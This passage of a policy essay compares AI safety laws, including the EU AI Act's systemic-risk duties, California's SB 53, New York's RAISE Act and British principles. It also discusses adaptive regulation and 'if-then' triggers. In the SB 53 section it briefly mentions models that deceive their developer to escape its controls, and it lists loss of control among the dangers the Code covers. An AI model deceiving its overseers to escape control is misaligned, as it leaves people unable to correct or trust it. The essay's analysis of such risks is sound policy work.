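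The definition of high-impact capabilities has a different problem. It compares models with one another, so an old model could fall below the most advanced level as newer ones overtake it, without becoming any safer. The category makes more sense as a way of choosing which models to examine first. The most advanced models have the shortest track records, so officials have reason to examine them most closely even before anyone can say how dangerous they are.

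Carey's strongest point is that developers help fill in the details of the law. They took part in drafting the Code, where the larger ones often preferred uncertain wording, and they apply it to their own models. Carey expects them to concentrate on dangers that engineers can measure. The third draft, for example, made it optional for developers to consider risks to fundamental rights. The final version does require every developer that signs to examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers therefore can't choose the whole list, but they still propose how much of each danger to accept.

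### Testing the criticism on incident reports

The duty to report serious incidents is a useful test of Carey's argument, because nobody needs to estimate the probability of something that has already happened. The harms that count under the Act are death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds deadlines, such as two days for an incident that affects critical infrastructure.

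If a model permanently disables part of a power grid, its developer must report this within two days, whatever the developer had previously written about acceptable risk. Carey's complaint that developers define the danger is therefore much weaker for these reports than for developers' predictions. A legislature can describe a harm and require a report when it occurs, even if it can't say how likely the harm is.

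Some uncertainty remains about who must report. The duty applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, so it depends on the category that Carey criticises. The Act also defines a serious incident as something that goes wrong with an AI *system*, the product that people use, while Article 55 applies to the developer of the *model* inside it. If a hospital's diagnostic tool harms a patient, the model's developer may not hear about it, or may blame the hospital's software. Carey calls this division between models and systems a blind spot, and the incident duty supports that description.

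The attack on Hugging Face shows another gap. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, so the duty may not have applied to OpenAI's unreleased prototype. It could have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, if that model was already on the European market. Officials would still have had to decide whether the theft of some datasets and passwords was serious enough to count.

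Incident reports are one way to gather the data needed to give these risks probabilities. If one containment failure in a hundred causes serious harm, a duty to report only serious harm produces one record for every hundred failures. Officials would learn much more, and sooner, if developers had to report every failure. The Code can require a developer to review its safety framework after a near miss, but this is a weaker duty than reporting every near miss to the authorities.

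### California, New York and Britain

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, also sets a computing threshold, at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties apply only to developers that have both a model above this threshold and yearly revenue above $500 million, so coverage depends on the company as well as the model.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. This is unusually precise about the harm, but the law doesn't say how small the chance of such an incident must be. A large developer must publish a framework for dealing with these risks and then follow it. A developer whose framework accepts considerable risk can therefore still comply with the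 law by following that framework.

Winter and Bullock approve of this modest approach. They distinguish transparency rules, which make a company publish information, from reporting rules, which make it report information to the government in confidence. Outside researchers can check what a company publishes, but a government can ask for more sensitive details if it keeps them confidential. They think most states lack the staff and security to handle such details, so they want states to require transparency, at least until Congress acts, and the federal government to require confidential reports.

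SB 53 requires some reports, including when a loss of control over a model injures someone. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so that provision wouldn't have covered it. Another provision covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A precise definition of harm makes the law easier to follow, but may exclude warnings that would help legislators improve the law.

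New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is also mainly a transparency law. An earlier version, which the state legislature passed in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Somebody other than the developer would eventually have had to decide how much risk was reasonable. The difference matters because a company can satisfy a duty to disclose its safety measures even if those measures are poor.

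In Britain, by contrast, a 2023 government white paper set out five principles, on safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. Under the safety principle, for example, AI should work in a "robust, secure and safe way". Parliament didn't turn these principles into a general AI law. Regulators apply them under their existing powers, so a medical regulator can decide what safety means for a diagnostic tool, and a financial regulator can decide what fairness means for a loan. This approach combines general wording with attention to particular uses. Its weakness is that no regulator has general authority over a model that every sector uses.

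| Law or policy | What it applies to | How detailed it is | Who supplies the missing content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: high-risk uses | Listed uses and regulated products | A detailed list, with duties stated as principles | Standards bodies |
| AI Act: systemic risk | The most capable general-purpose models | A numerical threshold, with duties stated as principles | The Code's drafters and each developer |
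| SB 53 | Frontier models and their largest developers | Numerical thresholds and required documents, with no limit on danger | Each developer |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Required documents and reports, with no limit on danger | Each developer |
| British principles | Uses within each regulator's field | Five principles | Existing regulators |

The American and European laws are most precise about things officials can count, such as computing operations, revenue and days. They are vague about how much care a developer must take, which depends on knowledge nobody has yet and on a judgement about how much danger to accept. This division is sensible while lawmakers are learning, but only if someone later uses what they learn to improve the vague requirements.

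### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why improving a law later is difficult. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people don't yet know which changes are needed. By the time they know, so many businesses and habits depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British Royal Commission early in the twentieth century, which thought that one of the worst problems with cars was the dust they raised from unpaved roads.

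Governments can respond to the dilemma by trying to learn about a technology sooner or by making it easier to change course later. Collingridge emphasised making decisions that are easy to correct. This doesn't always favour a light rule, because a ban may be easy to lift, whereas nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, a paper published by George Washington University in September 2026, identifies four features that emerging technologies often share and proposes a response to each. The examples in the last column are not from the paper.

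| Feature | Recommended response | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| People know little at first | Collect evidence and review the rule after it takes effect | Compare incident reports from before and after a testing rule |
| The technology keeps changing | Review and update the rule at regular intervals | Reconsider a computing threshold every year |
| Extreme harms or benefits are possible | Specify them and plan for them with scenarios | Rehearse the response to an AI attack on a power grid |
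| People react to the rule | Prepare to cope with harm as well as prevent it | Strengthen hospitals' computers in case developers evade the rule |

The paper recommends adaptive regulation, in which regulators keep learning and updating their rules, as the normal approach to emerging technologies. It treats regulations, like the technologies themselves, as having both benefits and risks. Adaptive regulation seems right for the first two features in the table, but regular updating is a poor response to an extreme, irreversible harm. The paper therefore adds scenario planning, which helps people imagine a disaster but doesn't show how much to spend on preventing it.

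### Scheduled reviews

The simplest way to make a law adapt is to set a date for reviewing it. Schrepel compared eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 and found that nearly all require regular reviews, typically every three to five years. The AI Act requires the Commission to reassess its lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year, and broader matters such as enforcement every four years.

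If leading developers keep quadrupling the computing power they use each year, their training runs will grow by a factor of 4⁴ = 256 between reviews held every four years, compared with a factor of four between annual reviews. Computing power isn't the same as danger, but with growth this fast, a review timetable that suits banks or food labels may be too slow for frontier AI.

A review also doesn't guarantee a revision. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) observes that legislators often struggle to agree, and that institutions then prefer stability to reopening the argument. It recommends collecting evidence throughout the life of a rule and training regulators to improve how they learn. This advice is useful, but even with better-informed regulators, there may not be enough votes to change a statute.

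Schrepel found that the AI Act does better than most of the other laws at linking evidence to revision. It creates an AI Office to monitor how the rules work and a board that can recommend amendments, and it specifies some of the evidence that reviews should consider. But only the Commission can start a formal revision, so a national regulator that notices a new danger must first persuade the Commission to act.

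### Duties that wait for a measured ability

Legislators can avoid some of this delay by writing the next rule before they need it. Winter and Bullock recommend "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified condition is met. For example, a law could require stronger security for any model that succeeds in more than half of a set of simulated attacks on industrial equipment. Until a model does this, the rule requires little of developers beyond running the tests.

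People who disagree about the probability of danger can still support such a rule, provided they agree about what should happen if the ability appears. Suppose the extra security would cost $200 million. A sceptic who thinks there is a 1% chance that any model will reach the trigger expects the rule to cost $2 million. A worried colleague who puts the chance at 60% expects it to cost $120 million, but thinks the money would be well spent.

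The Code of Practice already contains a version of this idea. Developers must describe the safeguards they will use at each risk tier and estimate when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far. But each developer designs its own tiers, so two developers could respond differently to the same ability. A legislature could avoid this by setting a common trigger, but it would need a reliable test for it.

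The main practical difficulty is that a test can become too easy for new models, as METR's longest tasks have, or fail to reveal what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers may also avoid testing for the ability. An independent tester chosen by the government would help, as would a second trigger that developers can't avoid by testing less, such as the amount of computing they use.

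Triggers based on money or computing are easier to verify but may soon become outdated. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its R1 system, released in January 2025. That figure excludes earlier research, so it understates the model's full cost, but the bill would probably still have missed R1 only months after the legislature passed it. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models are covered, because the agency could update the definition without a new statute.

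### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's broader proposal, which they call radical optionality, is that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well later. They begin with four assumptions:

1. AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to control them.
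3. A technology with great military importance will need some government oversight.
4. Governments will need years to build the necessary institutions.

They would therefore have governments hire experts, test models, protect employees who report dangers and help companies guard their models against theft. They would also require developers to share information. They think many such duties would be light. A federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden, for example, would have required about five companies to send the government an email every few months. The government abandoned that rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

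The proposal is "radical" because of how much governments would spend. Winter and Bullock argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being useless, the remaining 5% chance of improving such an important transition would easily justify its cost. Under profound uncertainty, nobody can defend the 5% figure either, so the argument works better as a break-even analysis. A $100 million testing programme is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a $1 trillion loss. A government can reasonably believe that a good programme exceeds such a low threshold without knowing by how much.

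Their case for avoiding stricter rules is weaker. They rely partly on the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. But as with Knight's factory extension, the conclusion depends on which past technologies count as similar. They also argue that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the danger, because authoritarian states would continue their research. That is possible, but it is a forecast about other countries, and it applies less to safeguards that any country can require without falling behind.

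A strict rule can sometimes also help keep options open. If a developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, governments can no longer withhold it. A temporary restriction might preserve that option while officials study the model. Winter and Bullock recognise part of this problem, since they want companies to protect unreleased models from theft. They also accept that preparation may no longer be enough if severe dangers appear. Their strategy therefore depends on officials recognising this in time to act.

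Another worry is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures provide information and expertise rather than powers to ban things, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies involved. They chose not to recommend broader emergency powers, partly because they think the US Department of War recently misused such powers to punish Anthropic in a contract dispute. The same powers might be valuable in a real emergency, so a legislature can't remove the danger of misuse without losing some ability to respond.

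### Who controls the revisions

A law that is easy to change gives companies repeated opportunities to influence it. Suppose an agency reviews a testing rule every year. A large developer can send lawyers and engineers to each review, while a charity that represents victims may be able to attend only the first. Over ten years, small concessions could weaken the rule more than legislators would have accepted in a single vote.

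Schrepel suggests checking whether regulators can both tighten and relax a rule. If they can only tighten it, they may keep restrictions that evidence has shown to be unnecessary. If they can only relax it, companies have much to gain from lobbying and nothing to lose. This is a useful test, although a regulator with both powers may still hear mostly from one side. Publishing the evidence for each change, as the National Institutes of Health did when it revised its rules on genetic engineering, would at least let outsiders challenge the change.

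Fixed rules don't prevent capture either, because companies can influence the original law and then benefit from the difficulty of changing it. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (Wansley, 2016) describes how delay can have the same effect. American agencies need a great deal of evidence to justify a new rule. While they collect it, a young industry grows and gains political influence. By the time they have enough evidence, the industry may be able to stop the rule.

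Wansley's examples in 2016 were fracking, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars. The Food and Drug Administration extended its authority to e-cigarettes in May of that year, when millions of Americans were already using them. Wansley recommends more experimental regulation to guard against such delay. This approach suits Collingridge's dilemma because an early, modest rule can produce evidence while the industry is still small, though the evidence may not arrive before a catastrophe.

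### Knowing what the law will be

Frequent revision also makes it harder for people to plan. A developer might design a model to use 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European threshold. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ halfway through training, the developer would have duties it didn't expect. It might have chosen different safeguards, or a different model, if it had known.

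Schrepel warns that a law officials can change at will may allow arbitrary enforcement, and therefore wants limits on how they change it. A legislature could require advance notice, a published explanation and a chance for people to comment. It could also limit how far an agency may move a threshold without a vote. These steps make the process of revision more predictable even when nobody can predict the new threshold, but they also slow the process down.

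The Commission could protect the developer in the example by applying the lower threshold only to training runs that begin after the announcement. But if it lowered the threshold because new evidence showed that models of that size were dangerous, the exemption would cover the models that caused the concern. The EU's two-year allowance for models released before August 2025 involves a similar compromise. A fairer exemption would give developers extra time for paperwork and routine tests, but require them to fix a serious danger as soon as anyone finds it.
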